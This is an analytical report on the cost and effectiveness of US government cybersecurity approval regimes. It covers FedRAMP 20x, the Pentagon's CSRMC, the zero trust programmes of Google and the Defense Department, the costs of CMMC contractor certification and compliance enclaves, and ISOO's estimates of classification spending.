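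Some repetition is justified because a drone that is safe to use on a guarded base may be much easier to attack near a front line, and the second official is responsible for that risk. Carroll proposes making acceptance automatic for defined classes of system that meet published critical controls. She would exclude the most dangerous cases, such as nuclear command systems, and have AI agents continuously test the approved systems by attacking them. The proposal depends on those agents finding the flaws that a second human assessor would have found.

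### A succession of defence regimes

The Pentagon adopted a department-wide security approval process called DITSCAP in 1997, replaced it with DIACAP in 2007 and began switching to the Risk Management Framework (RMF) in 2014. In 2025 its acting chief information officer, Katie Arrington, said she was "blowing up the RMF".

That September the Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War, announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. The department said the old framework's static checklists and manual processes slowed the delivery of secure systems and left existing ones exposed. The new construct has five phases, from design to operations, and ten principles, including automation, continuous monitoring, reciprocity and a focus on critical controls.

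Security companies welcomed the CSRMC's aims but noted its lack of detail. AFCEA's *Defense Industry Welcomes Initial CSRMC Policy* reports that the department released a graphic and a two-page outline, and that a government shutdown delayed the implementation plan and funding. Joe Saunders of RunSafe Security argued that checking risks line by line suited an earlier period, and that engineers can now eliminate whole classes of risk at once. Magdalena LoGrande of Sigma Defense asked whether only the name had changed. She thought the old framework was already moving in the same direction but lacked enforcement and support from leaders.

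Michael Smith of DigiCert, who had lived through several of these reforms, told AFCEA that leaders always promise an end to checklists. He expects the checklists to return, because an organisation that has to demonstrate each control must test it and document the result. If he is right, frequent reform may slow learning, because each new regime makes some old templates and habits obsolete, as new reactor designs did in France.

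The construct had produced more policy than measurable results by late 2026. GovCIO Media's *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway* reports that the new chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told a conference that year that the overhaul had begun and that reciprocity would be one of its foundations, but she gave no figures for approval times. *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (Lopez, 2026) reports that in July the department also suspended the next phase of its separate certification scheme for contractors.

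The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September, makes some of these ideas policy. It directs the department's organisations to consider existing software before building or buying more, and to release updates through authorized automated pipelines. It also makes senior officials responsible for setting common data standards for continuous authorization. These standards could make evidence easier to share between services, which would address one cause of failed reciprocity.

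Carroll thinks it is too early to judge the construct. She expects it to help cloud applications that fit existing shared platforms, but doubts it will help new commercial products or equipment such as drones as much. The construct also does not govern the intelligence agencies' requirements, so a system that needs both kinds of approval will still go through two processes.

### FedRAMP's record year

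Civilian government has better figures. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which dates from 2011 and assesses unclassified cloud services once so that many agencies can reuse the result. In a July progress report, FedRAMP (2025) put its average over the previous five years at under 50 approvals a year, and MeriTalk (2025) gives 49 for fiscal 2024. FedRAMP (2025) recorded 144 in fiscal 2025, which ended that September.

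| Measure | Before the push | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals in the year | 49 | 144 |
| Services waiting for final review | Nearly 90 | Under 15 by July |
| Time for final review | More than a year | Under 30 days by September |

Officials linked the improvement to FedRAMP 20x, a more automated approval process that GSA announced in March 2025. Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025) reports GSA's estimate that approval had taken about five weeks since 20x launched, down from more than a year. But 20x accounted for only 13 of the 144 approvals, so automated assessment cannot explain most of the increase. GSA (2025) counted 114 approvals for the year by July, when 20x produced its first four. The July progress report also gives the five-week figure for services in the traditional queue.

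FedRAMP's push to clear its backlog is a better explanation for the rise in approvals. By December 2024, it had made this its overriding priority and moved nearly all its staff to the task. Approvals rose to 2.9 times the previous year's total. If a third of the staff had worked on reviews before and almost all did in 2025, output could have risen that much with no change in the labour spent on each review.

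Once its backlog is cleared, FedRAMP could not keep approving 131 traditional services a year unless applications rose further. By late July it had received 69 traditional packages in the fiscal year, already more than in any previous full year, but that rate gives only about 83 a year. The total number of approved services also suggests a temporary surge. FedRAMP had approved a little more than 350 services before fiscal 2025, and adding 144 gives about 500. MeriTalk's *FedRAMP Hits 500 Authorized Cloud Services* reported 502 in the programme's public marketplace before new rules came out in June 2026. The total is too rough to give an annual rate, since services can leave the list and the autumn 2025 shutdown interrupted the work.

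FedRAMP also narrowed its final review. Its board told reviewers to ensure agencies had enough information to judge the risk, instead of trying to eliminate all risk themselves. At least 75 of the services in the backlog already had an agency's approval, so the change removed part of a second check and may have reduced protection only slightly. But a narrower review should take less time even if the reviewers have not become any better at it.

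Reviewers who handled more than 100 packages in a year probably also became faster. To measure that learning, FedRAMP would need to record the hours spent on comparable packages under the same review standard. Its published totals combine any gain from practice with the effects of the extra staff and the narrower review.

Most of the reported reduction is in the last stage alone. At the start of fiscal 2025, a new service could expect the whole process to take two to three years if it found an agency to sponsor it. Carroll cites GAO's finding that agencies wanted new cloud services but avoided sponsoring them because of the cost, including extra staff or contractors. In 2024, GAO also reported complaints from agencies that cloud companies often submitted incomplete documents. Counting the days from final submission to approval does not capture either problem.

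FedRAMP acknowledges that its requirements also in effect forced companies to build separate government versions of their services, which were more expensive and lower in quality than the commercial originals. Nearly every service approved in fiscal 2023 and 2024 was a separate government version.

### The 20x pilots

Under the traditional method, companies describe their controls in writing and an assessor checks them once a year. Under 20x, the company's own software repeatedly tests whether the service meets a set of Key Security Indicators, and an independent assessor examines the tests. 20x also drops the requirement for an agency sponsor, which had kept newcomers out.

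FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* describes the first pilot, which ran from April to September 2025 at the lowest of three impact levels. Companies submitted 26 complete packages, and FedRAMP finished reviewing 13 of them. It did not finish the other 13 because demand exceeded what the review team could handle. Human labour therefore still limited an approval method built around automation.

The largest group of applicants made software for managing governance, risk and compliance. These companies probably find compliance easier than most, so an ordinary cloud company may take longer.

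The second pilot, at the middle level, was more selective. FedRAMP (2026) admitted only priority AI services, certain products the programme urgently needed, such as compliance tools, and companies that had passed the first pilot. It received 14 qualifying submissions. A first group, limited to three companies, won approval on 6 March 2026, and six more companies had followed by 27 April. Reviews went much faster when companies supplied data in a consistent format, explained their evidence briefly and defined what would count as a failed test. FedRAMP can publish these lessons for any newcomer to use, unlike a company's relationship with a particular official.

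FedRAMP had hoped to open 20x to all companies at the lower two impact levels by the end of March 2026. The rules that made it widely available came out on 24 June (FedScoop, *FedRAMP 20x widely available to cloud services*) and replaced the impact levels with classes A to D. FedRAMP announced the first full 20x certification, in Class C, on 2 November, more than 19 months after 20x launched. In mid-October it was still asking for comments on the requirements for a Class D pilot. So by December 2026 the new system had working rules, but too few full certifications to show how long an ordinary application would take.

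The new rules tighten some security checks and loosen others. A daily automated test can catch a setting that somebody changes the week after a yearly audit. FedRAMP's new standard for handling vulnerabilities also requires companies to search for weaknesses more often and more deeply than the old scans did. But companies can make significant changes after notifying their customers, without waiting for permission. In the second pilot, assessors were unsure how deeply to test.

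FedRAMP reports that the new method improves security, but it runs the scheme and has not published a comparison of breaches or serious flaws under the old and new methods. Protection has changed along with overhead, and it is unknown whether protection is now stronger or weaker overall. 20x also covers only unclassified services, and most of its approvals so far are at the lower levels, so it offers little evidence about systems that must withstand a foreign intelligence service.

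In fiscal 2025, agencies reused existing FedRAMP approvals 350 times, which is direct evidence that some reciprocity works when agencies rely on the same assessment. FedRAMP stopped showing these figures publicly in July 2026, so reuse is now harder to track. It had opened a consultation on reporting assessment costs in January 2026.

### Product evaluation and cryptographic modules

Governments have evaluated individual security products for longer than they have approved cloud services. The main international standard, the Common Criteria, succeeded the American scheme in which Digital had sought its A1 rating. The Common Criteria let vendors choose one of seven assurance levels, and the higher levels required deeper and slower analysis.

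The countries that recognise each other's certificates originally accepted evaluations up to the fourth level. In 2014 they limited general recognition to the second level and gave a central role to protection profiles, which are standard lists of requirements for one type of product, such as a firewall. The United States had already moved in this direction. Standard profiles save work because vendors and laboratories no longer have to negotiate what to test, and laboratories can reuse their test methods. The reform also replaced some deep evaluations with shallower ones, so a fall in the average time or cost would not prove that laboratories had learned to do the same work faster or at lower cost.

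Cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt data, go through a separate American and Canadian programme. An accredited laboratory tests the module, and government reviewers then check the laboratory's report. Vendors have at times waited more than a year for the review. Faster laboratory testing cannot shorten the total wait if the reviewers are the bottleneck. Similarly, automated tests did not prevent a queue in the first 20x pilot.

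A correction to a module can require a new validation, so while it waits, an agency may have to choose between an approved version with a known flaw and a corrected version without a certificate. In October 2026, FedRAMP opened a consultation on updating its rules for using these modules.

### The reports Congress has ordered

Section 1521 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 may produce better data on military approvals. According to Carroll, it sets mandatory timelines for ATOs across the department, creates an appeal procedure for delayed cases and requires officials to justify delays in writing. The department must also send Congress biannual reports on its approvals, refusals and workforce qualifications. Carroll considers it the only reform so far that directly changes officials' incentives, because it makes them accountable for delays as well as breaches.

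The reports could provide the missing baseline if the department defines its terms well. It would need to measure time from when a programme first looks for an official, since counting from a complete package would leave out the worst delays. It would also need to separate first approvals from renewals, and newcomers from established contractors. It could have an independent team attack a random sample of approved systems each year and record the serious flaws, to detect whether checks had become lighter.

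Deadlines may distort the figures. An official short of time could return a package as incomplete and restart the clock, or approve it after a hasty review. Staff shortages make both more likely. FedRAMP ended fiscal 2025 with nearly ten vacant government posts during a federal hiring freeze, and named recruitment and retention as its biggest risk. The military's authorizing officials are also overstretched. Section 1521 does not apply to their counterparts in the intelligence agencies, who approve many of the systems that face the most capable attackers.

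## Programme records: adopting zero trust

Many of the agencies that wait months for security approval are also rebuilding their networks around zero trust, a design that checks every request. Google started moving to zero trust in about 2010, and the US Defense Department published its strategy for doing so in 2022. More than a decade separates the two, so comparing their records should give some idea of whether later adopters have an easier time.

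### How a zero trust system handles a request

Suppose an employee opens the payroll system from a laptop. The request goes first to a gateway, because the laptop has no direct route to the payroll server. The gateway identifies the employee, usually by a password and a second proof such as a security key. It also checks a digital certificate to confirm that the laptop belongs to the organisation, and may check that its software is up to date. It then applies the policy on who may use payroll and on which devices. If the request passes, the gateway opens an encrypted connection to payroll alone and logs the decision. The employee has to pass the checks again to reach another system.

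A thief who has only the employee's password can't get in without the certificate. An intruder who controls the laptop may get in, but can reach only what that employee could, so zero trust is most useful for limiting the damage after a break-in.

| Part of the system | One-time work | Recurring work |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Connect every application to a common login | Add, change and remove accounts |
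| Devices | List every device and install certificates | Renew certificates and check each device's state |
| Policy | Write the first access rules | Revise them as jobs and applications change |
| Applications | Adapt or replace old software | Maintain gateways and handle exceptions |
| Logging | Set up collection | Store the records and investigate anomalies |

The one-time work depends mostly on how much old software an organisation has. The recurring work depends on its size and on how often its staff, devices and applications change.

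### Google's BeyondCorp

Google called its programme BeyondCorp. Staff working from home or a hotel had to connect through a virtual private network (VPN), and Google (2019) lists productivity among its reasons for wanting something better. Saltonstall (2017) dates the start to 2010 in *How to use BeyondCorp to ditch your VPN, improve security*. In a guide for other organisations, Google says the move took nearly a decade and is still evolving as technologies and threats change.

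*Migrating to BeyondCorp* (Peck, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) describes how Google adopted zero trust. Google built a new network with the final restrictions already in place and moved computers onto it as they became ready. It had considered closing off servers one at a time on the old network, but expected this to be hard to coordinate and to disrupt people's work. While each computer was still on the old network, a simulator on it recorded any traffic that the new network would have blocked. Google automatically moved computers that had no such traffic.

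Preparing to move devices took much longer than moving them. Google spent years making its office networks check device certificates, and needed several more before it could use its device inventory to decide how much access each machine should have. Once most web applications were behind the gateway, the automatic process moved more than half of the company's devices within a year.

The remaining devices were harder to move. Some design software relied on shared network drives that lacked strong encryption and authentication, and other programs had to contact licence servers in ways the gateway could not handle. Each case needed its own diagnosis and repair. Because the easy devices went first, a forecast based on that first year's pace would have been too optimistic.

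Peck and colleagues report that the work of using and supporting VPNs fell immediately. By their "rough estimates", the resulting productivity gains easily exceeded the cost of implementing BeyondCorp. If so, BeyondCorp's overhead was negative, because it replaced an older control that was more trouble to use. But they publish neither the estimates nor the costs, and they worked for Google, which had begun to sell a related product. Google also already preferred browser-based applications, which are the easiest to put behind a gateway. A company with decades of old software would probably gain less and spend more.

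BeyondCorp's share of issues reaching Google's support staff fell from 0.8 to 0.3 per cent, even as the programme expanded to more people and riskier kinds of work. Peck and colleagues credit better documentation, training and messages to staff, which suggests that the organisation was learning. Some of the fall may simply reflect that people who had moved to BeyondCorp a year earlier needed less help. The paper reports no attack tests, so its figures measure the burden on staff but not the protection they gained.

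### The US defence programme

In December 2021 Congress told the Defense Department to develop a zero trust strategy, and the department published one the following October. The strategy divides the work into 152 activities, of which 91 are "target" and 61 are "advanced". Every part of the department must complete the target activities by 30 September 2027, the end of fiscal 2027.

The public budget figures are too sparse to show a trend. C4ISRNET (2024) reports a fiscal 2025 request of just over $977 million for zero trust. Potomac Officers Club's *DOD Requests Additional Budget for Cyber Operations in FY25* adds nearly $300 million for identity management, much of which zero trust also needs. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Cyber Budget Request* (2025) and MeriTalk give totals for later years.

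| Fiscal year | Request for all cyber activities | Request for zero trust |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $14.5 billion | Just over $977 million |
| 2026 | $15.1 billion | No separate figure |
| 2027 | Nearly $20.5 billion | No separate figure |

The 36 per cent rise in the total for 2027 can't substitute for the missing figures, because the total also includes spending on offensive operations and research. Even a complete series could mislead, because the "transition" budget line should shrink once the migration ends, while the cost of staff who run the new system may appear under ordinary computing.

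The law also required each part of the department to submit a plan that included its expected spending. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Compliance with the FY 2022 National Defense Authorization* (2025) examined 11 of the 45 plans and found seven complete. The Defense Media Activity could not plan properly because it did not have a full list of its equipment. The National Guard Bureau submitted its plan 107 days late and without most of the required contents, because its officials had assumed that the Army's and Air Force's plans would cover its systems. The auditors checked whether the plans had the required contents, but did not add up the spending or test anyone's defences.

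They also found that the department had not finished its policies for weapons or for operational technology, the computers that control equipment such as hospital ventilation. Constant checks could delay the release of a munition and make a mission fail. The acting chief information officer promised policies for operational technology by December 2025, and for infrastructure and weapons by December 2026. Bernstein (2026) reports in *Pentagon turns cybersecurity focus to weapons systems, operational technology* that defence leaders were still working to secure old hardware that month. These systems will probably cost more to convert than office networks, so the average cost could rise as the programme reaches them, even if engineers have become better at the work.

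GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) found that four of the department's 24 major business computing programmes had no plan to implement zero trust by the deadline. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) found that almost all of the 22 civilian agencies it covered had plans, but only five had fully followed federal guidance as of August 2026. Officials' reasons included limited staff and funding. GAO told several departments, including Education and Energy, to finish identifying the people and other users on their networks. Google's published advice can't shorten that task much, because every organisation has to find out for itself what is on its network.

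### Flank Speed and the first ready-made systems

The programme's best-documented success is the Navy's Flank Speed, a cloud service built on Microsoft products that staff use for email, documents and other everyday work. The Navy launched it in 2021 as a new system instead of adapting an old one. GovCIO Media & Research reports that the Navy had already moved some people to an earlier system, Cloud 42, before dropping it and starting again, so a full account of Flank Speed's cost would include the abandoned work.

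In spring 2024 the department's zero trust office sponsored a "purple team" test of Flank Speed, in which attackers and defenders work together to find weaknesses. The U.S. Navy reports that Flank Speed completed all 91 target activities, three years before the deadline, and 60 of the 61 advanced ones. Randy Resnick, the department's chief zero trust officer, took the result as proof that zero trust defences are very effective against the latest attacks.

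This is better evidence than an audit of plans, because testers tried to break in. But the assessors also relied on demonstrations, the participants had two months to prepare, and Microsoft helped to assess a service built on its own products. The Navy's account doesn't give the number of attacks that succeeded, the time they took or the cost of the service. The number of users is also uncertain. The Navy puts it at more than 560,000 and GovCIO Media & Research at more than 470,000, so estimates of the cost per user could differ by about a fifth.

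Other parts of the department can now buy a system that has already passed an assessment. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs many of the department's networks, offers a package called Thunderdome, which covered 85 of the 91 target activities in January 2025. Arrington (2025) told Congress that May, in *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence Posture of Department of Defense*, that Thunderdome and Flank Speed had reached the advanced level and that Fort Zero, a commercial system from Dell, had reached the target level. The department was sponsoring 15 such assessments that year.

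Ready-made systems can also cause delay. The Inspector General's auditors found that the Defense Finance and Accounting Service had left part of its plan unfinished while it waited to learn what Thunderdome would include. The legal services agency submitted no plan because it needed information from DISA, which hosts its systems. Both acted reasonably, since building their own versions of something DISA was about to supply would have wasted money, but they remained dependent on DISA's timetable.

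### Progress during 2026

The deadline still stood in November 2026, with less than 11 months to go. Mitchell (2026), in *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security*, reports that DISA was looking for a company to prototype a department-wide identity system, which it called the "critical first layer" of its zero trust design. A basic part of the common design was therefore still at the prototype stage four years after the strategy. This does not prove that the department will miss its deadline, because the Army and Navy have their own identity systems, which DISA has been linking together.

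Running the finished systems will take skilled labour. DISA's director, Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, told a conference that month that operating a zero trust environment is "non-trivial" (Harper, 2026, *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era*). Staff have to configure firewalls, network equipment and policy enforcement points, then adjust them as a military operation changes. Stanton said that giving such a system to a command without trained operators would not work, and DISA is developing the training alongside the technology.

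Stanton also wants software to make many of these changes automatically, because attackers who use AI will move too fast for manual defence. He warned that automation will be unsafe until the department simplifies and standardises its networks, since nobody can predict the side effects of changing a system they don't fully understand. His argument supports both sides of the dispute over overhead, since standard designs should make each change easier while faster attackers force defenders to make more of them.

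### Whether later adopters finish faster or pay less

Flank Speed went from launch to full target compliance in about three years, while BeyondCorp took nearly a decade. Some of that difference is probably because the Navy started later. Google had to write its own gateway and migration tools, while the Navy could buy mature products from Microsoft and learn from DISA and the other military services. But the projects also differed greatly in scope. Google converted a working company, including its old software, and the Navy built one new service. The Navy's older networks would be a fairer comparison with Google.

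Evidence on price is weaker. Google now sells a version of BeyondCorp as a cloud service. Communications Today gives the price as $6 per user per month and repeats Google's claim that customers can deploy it in days rather than months. Customers don't have to build a gateway, but they still have to list their devices, write their policies and replace incompatible software.

A later adopter's budget request suggests how large that remaining work can be. FedScoop reports that the US Justice Department requested $110.3 million for fiscal 2027 to move its unclassified and national security systems to zero trust. At $6 per person a month, that would buy a year of Google's service for about 1.5 million people, many times the department's workforce. The request covers much more than remote access, and Congress may not grant it in full. Even so, a low subscription price is poor evidence that the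 whole migration has become cheap.

Companies that sell zero trust products pay consultants to calculate their customers' return on investment. These studies are weak evidence even when the arithmetic is correct. The seller can usually steer the consultants towards satisfied customers, so the studies leave out failed and unfinished migrations. Much of the claimed benefit may also come from breaches that did not happen, which nobody can observe. If a product costs $2 million, saves $1 million in labour and supposedly prevents $3 million in expected losses, the return is 100 per cent. If it really prevents only $1 million, the return is zero, but the customer's accounts would look the same unless a breach occurred.

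### Activity counts and attack resistance

Counts of completed activities are the most common public measure of progress, and they are useful for finding organisations that have barely started. They show little about how much work is involved, because an inventory of users and a change to every application can each count as one activity. A system may have completed 85 of the 91 activities, or 93 per cent, but the last six could take more work than the first 85.

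The list also specifies which controls to adopt, but not how much protection they must provide. If a future adopter completed all 91 activities for half of what the Navy paid, constant-control cost would have halved. To measure constant-protection cost, the department would need to give equally capable testers the same time and starting access every year, let them use the latest attack methods, and record how far they got and what the defence cost per user.

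A real intrusion may provide some of that information. In late November 2026, *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (Stone and Satter, 2026) reported a breach that could expose large amounts of tactical, personnel and logistics data. Experts cited in *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks* (Bernstein, 2026) concluded that zero trust is a moving target and not an end state. Zero trust assumes that some intruders will get in, so the breach alone doesn't show that it failed. Better evidence would be how many other systems the hackers could reach from the first one they entered.

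## Spending records: defence contractors and protected information

The US military also depends on about 200,000 private companies, which keep designs, specifications and maintenance records on their own computers. Foreign states try to steal that information. The companies treat security as a business expense, so their records include its cost in dollars, unlike approval queues and activity counts.

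### How the contractor certification works

GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) traces the rules to 2016. Since then, companies have had to apply 15 basic security requirements to protect federal contract information, which is unpublished details of government contracts. The Defense Department has set 110 requirements for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive and legally restricted but not classified. At first, companies mostly attested to their own compliance. In 2019 the department's Inspector General found that companies did not consistently meet the requirements.

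The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks whether companies do what they have promised. After complaints about cost and complexity, the department announced a simpler version in 2021 and finalized it in 2024.

| Level | Information | Requirements | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 | Self-assessment every year |
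| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | Self-assessment or outside assessment every three years |
| 3 | The most critical of that information | 134 | Government assessment every three years |

Companies at CMMC Level 2 need an outside assessor if the information they handle is related to defence. Only Level 3 is meant specifically to stop the persistent, well-resourced attackers that high-assurance security must withstand, so most CMMC spending is for more ordinary protection.

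The department planned to introduce the scheme in four phases. Self-assessments began in November 2025. Outside assessments were to follow on 10 November 2026, Level 3 assessments in November 2027 and full coverage a year later. DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2* reports that the department suspended the second phase on 13 July 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026), contracting officers must also remove outside and Level 3 assessments from existing contracts.

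Self-assessments continue, along with some government checks. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that in October a task force outlined short- and medium-term changes. *CMMC Pause*, a summary by the security company Hive Systems, lists clearer marking of sensitive information, credit for work under other security schemes, and a narrower restart of the second phase. At the end of October these were still options, and the department had set no new date.

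### What certification costs

The department published its own estimates with the 2024 rule, the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024).

| Assessment | Small company | Larger company |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 self-assessment, each year | About $6,000 | About $4,000 |
| Level 2 self-assessment, every three years | About $37,000 | About $49,000 |
| Level 2 outside assessment, every three years | About $105,000 | About $118,000 |
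| Level 3 government assessment, every three years | Over $10,000 | Over $40,000 |

The department estimated higher Level 1 costs for small companies because it assumed they would hire outside help. At Level 2, small companies would pay almost as much as larger ones, so their cost per employee is far higher. An outside assessment works out at $35,000 a year for a small company, or $1,750 per employee if it has 20. A company with 2,000 employees would pay about $20 per employee.

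These estimates include the cost of checking security controls but not of implementing them. DefenseScoop quotes the department's reasoning that companies should already have paid for the Level 1 and 2 controls, because older contract rules required them by the end of 2017. The Inspector General's findings suggest that many had not. Those companies still face that cost when they seek certification, and the official figure leaves most of it out.

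At Level 3 the department did estimate the cost of the controls, because 24 of the requirements were new. It expected a small company to spend about $2.7 million initially and then $490,000 a year, and a larger company to spend about $21 million and then $4.1 million a year. The assessment fee is less than half a per cent of a small company's initial cost, so a cheaper assessment would barely reduce the cost of defending against a capable state.

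CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* divides a small contractor's costs into the assessment itself, preparing evidence, and fixing whatever is missing. These costs should fall at different rates as the contractor gains experience. It can reuse most of its evidence when it is reassessed three years later, and it fixes an old gap only once, but an assessor still has to examine the system each time.

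Contractors' own accounts suggest that the assessment is not the main expense. The department received more than 1,100 responses when it asked for comments on the suspension. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told reporters that over half supported the pause (SC Media, *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback*, 2026). According to Hive Systems, Federal News Network examined internal summaries of 997 of the responses, about half of which came from defence companies. Respondents often blamed their expenses on software licences, specialised systems, documentation and uncertainty about which information they had to protect. Some also named the assessors' fees.

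Surveys by companies in the compliance business support the same conclusion. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a Redspin survey in which most contractors had reached Level 2 or were still working towards it, and security spending had largely stayed the same. If outside assessments had been the main cost, spending should have dropped when the department suspended them. However, some contractors may have kept spending because they expected the requirement to return, and Redspin's respondents probably care more about certification than most contractors do.

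Self-reported readiness is also unreliable. In *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*, Kovacs (2026) describes the pattern in the title using surveys by two other vendors, Kiteworks and CyberSheath. A company that overestimates its compliance will also underestimate the cost of compliance, because it leaves out the work it has not done.

The department justified the pause partly by citing a Small Business Administration estimate that the later phases could cost small and medium-sized businesses more than $7 billion a year. ExecutiveGov puts the number of contractors that need Level 2 certification at about 80,000. Dividing $7 billion among them gives $87,500 a year each, two and a half times the department's estimate for an outside assessment of a small company. The $87,500 probably includes some of the cost of the controls themselves. If so, much of that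 cost will remain during the pause, since the controls are still compulsory.

Adding contractors' costs to the government's would count some money twice. Stacy Bostjanick, a defence official who worked on CMMC, said in Federal News Network's *DoD shepherds CMMC through Trump deregulatory initiative* (2025) that companies would pass on their compliance costs and that weapons programme budgets would rise. A company may report an expense in a survey that the government has already partly repaid.

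### Too few assessors

By December 2025 the scheme's accreditation body, the Cyber AB, had authorised 92 assessment organisations. There were 633 certified assessors, of whom 290 were qualified to lead a team. Assessing 80,000 companies every three years means about 26,700 assessments a year. Each organisation would have to complete about 290 a year, and each lead assessor would have to lead about 92, or nearly two a week.

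GAO found that the department had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors. Officials said they could waive the requirement, but GAO warned that frequent waivers would undermine the scheme's purpose. Experts in Host (2026), *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, call for thousands of assessment organisations instead of about 100, to shorten waits and lower fees.

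The shortage of assessors makes their fees a poor measure of effort. Assessors can charge more for the same work while they are scarce, and their fees should fall when competitors arrive, even if nobody has learned to assess a network faster. As with FedRAMP's reviews, detecting any learning would require a record of hours spent on similar systems.

Rule changes could also undo some of that learning. The scheme still uses the 2020 version of the 110 requirements, although NIST replaced it in May 2024. Officials told GAO that revising the training and examinations for the newer version could take up to a year. Until the department adopts it, contractors are paying to run the older controls, which attackers have had more than six years to work around.

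In *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*, Ramish and Prince (2026) quote Davies's view that the scheme was "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the defence industry quickly. She also insisted that the pause cut red tape without reducing security. The Cyber AB, which depends on the scheme, replied that private assessment is the opposite of bureaucracy, but it supported reducing duplicate paperwork and inconsistent interpretations. The pause lowers overhead, but it also restores the reliance on companies' own word that led the department to create the certification. Nobody will know the effect on security without testing the companies' defences.

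The existing cost figures cannot show whether certification improves protection, but the National Security Agency (NSA) could collect data that might. It already offers contractors free automated tests that imitate hackers inside their networks, and more than 500 contractors had taken part as of August 2025. The agency could record how far the same test got each year at companies with and without an outside assessment, then compare the two groups.

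### How a compliance enclave saves money

A compliance enclave, which has its own accounts, email and file storage, saves money by keeping most of a company's computers outside the rules. Suppose a parts maker has 200 employees, 20 of whom work with protected drawings. The whole company network must meet the 110 requirements if the drawings can move anywhere on it, but if they stay inside the enclave, the assessor can concentrate on those 20 people and the systems they use.

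The example below spreads the department's $105,000 estimate for an outside assessment over three years. It assumes that the controls cost $500 a year for each person covered, and that the assessment costs half as much for the smaller system.

| | Whole company | Enclave |
|---|---|---|
| People covered by the rules | 200 | 20 |
| Controls, per year | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Assessment, per year | $35,000 | $17,500 |
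| Total, per year | $135,000 | $27,500 |
| Cost per person covered | $675 | $1,375 |

When the company stops applying the controls to nine-tenths of its staff, its bill falls by 80 per cent, but its cost per person covered doubles because the assessment fee is spread over fewer people. An observer could report either a large saving or a sharp rise in unit cost, although only the number of people covered has changed.

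The separation also slows people down. An engineer may have to log in to a second computer to open a drawing, and may not be able to email it to a colleague or send it straight to a machine on the factory floor. If an hour of work costs $60, each minute a day that all 20 employees lose costs the company $4,600 over 230 working days. The enclave's saving of $107,500 disappears once each employee loses about 23 minutes a day.

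If 120 of the 200 employees need the drawings and the assessor charges the full fee, the enclave saves only $40,000 a year. Each lost minute per day costs $27,600, so a daily delay of about a minute and a half cancels the saving. Enclaves therefore suit companies where a few people handle sensitive information. In a company whose whole business depends on that information, as an AI developer's may depend on its model weights, most of the staff would have to work inside the enclave.

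A company can also rent an enclave that a provider has designed once for many customers. PreVeil says in its *CMMC Reform RFI Proposal* that more than 3,000 small and medium contractors use its encrypted email and file storage. Customers don't have to design their own systems, and they can reuse the provider's documents in their assessments. A cloud provider that stores protected information needs FedRAMP approval or the equivalent, a fixed cost that it can recover from all its customers.

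The government has tried the same approach. GAO describes two pilots. Valion Cloud had 75 participants in July 2025, and an Army pilot is meant to create a marketplace of secure enclaves for small companies. The department estimates that Level 3 would cost one small company $2.7 million at the start and $490,000 a year. If 75 companies could split that cost equally, each would pay $36,000 at the start and about $6,500 a year. The real saving would be smaller, because a bigger service costs more to run and each company must still train its staff and control who has access.

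Sharing an enclave also changes the risk, because one break-in may expose files from thousands of companies instead of one. The provider can afford better security than a small manufacturer, and end-to-end encryption, which PreVeil uses, prevents the provider from reading the files. But the larger store of files may attract more capable attackers, so part of the saving may have to be spent on security.

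### Twenty-three years of classification costs

The longest record of this kind of spending covers the protection of classified information. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the US National Archives that oversees the government's classification system, published estimates of what agencies and contractors spent on this protection in fiscal years 1995 to 2017. The spending included background checks, guards, safes, secure computers and training.

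| Fiscal year | Estimated government cost |
|---|---|
| 1995 | $2.7 billion |
| 2000 | $4.3 billion |
| 2005 | $7.7 billion |
| 2010 | $10.2 billion |
| 2015 | $16.2 billion |

Government spending rose sixfold in 20 years, or nearly fourfold after inflation. The combined total for government and industry grew more slowly, from $5.6 billion for 1995 to about $18 billion for 2017, or roughly twofold after inflation. The trends differ because ISOO's estimate for industry fell from $2.9 billion for 1995 to about $1 billion for 2000.

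The fall in estimated contractor costs is more likely to come from the estimation method than from cheaper security. Contractors record security costs in different categories from agencies, so ISOO extrapolated from a sample of companies that volunteered their figures. A different group of volunteers could produce a very different national estimate.

The government figures have similar problems. Agencies estimated their own costs, and had to decide how much of a guard's salary or a computer network's cost to attribute to protecting classified information. For many years the published total left out the CIA and other large intelligence agencies, whose costs were classified. The estimate also fell by 14 per cent in fiscal 2012 and rose by 29 per cent in fiscal 2014, which is more than the price of guards, safes and background checks changes in a year.

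Even an accurate total would not show the cost of protecting one secret, because the amount of protected material also changed. ISOO counted derivative classification decisions, in which officials mark a new document as secret because it draws on existing secrets. Agencies reported about 92 million of these decisions for 2011 and 53 million for 2015. Dividing the government's costs by these counts gives about $120 per decision in 2011 and $300 in 2015.

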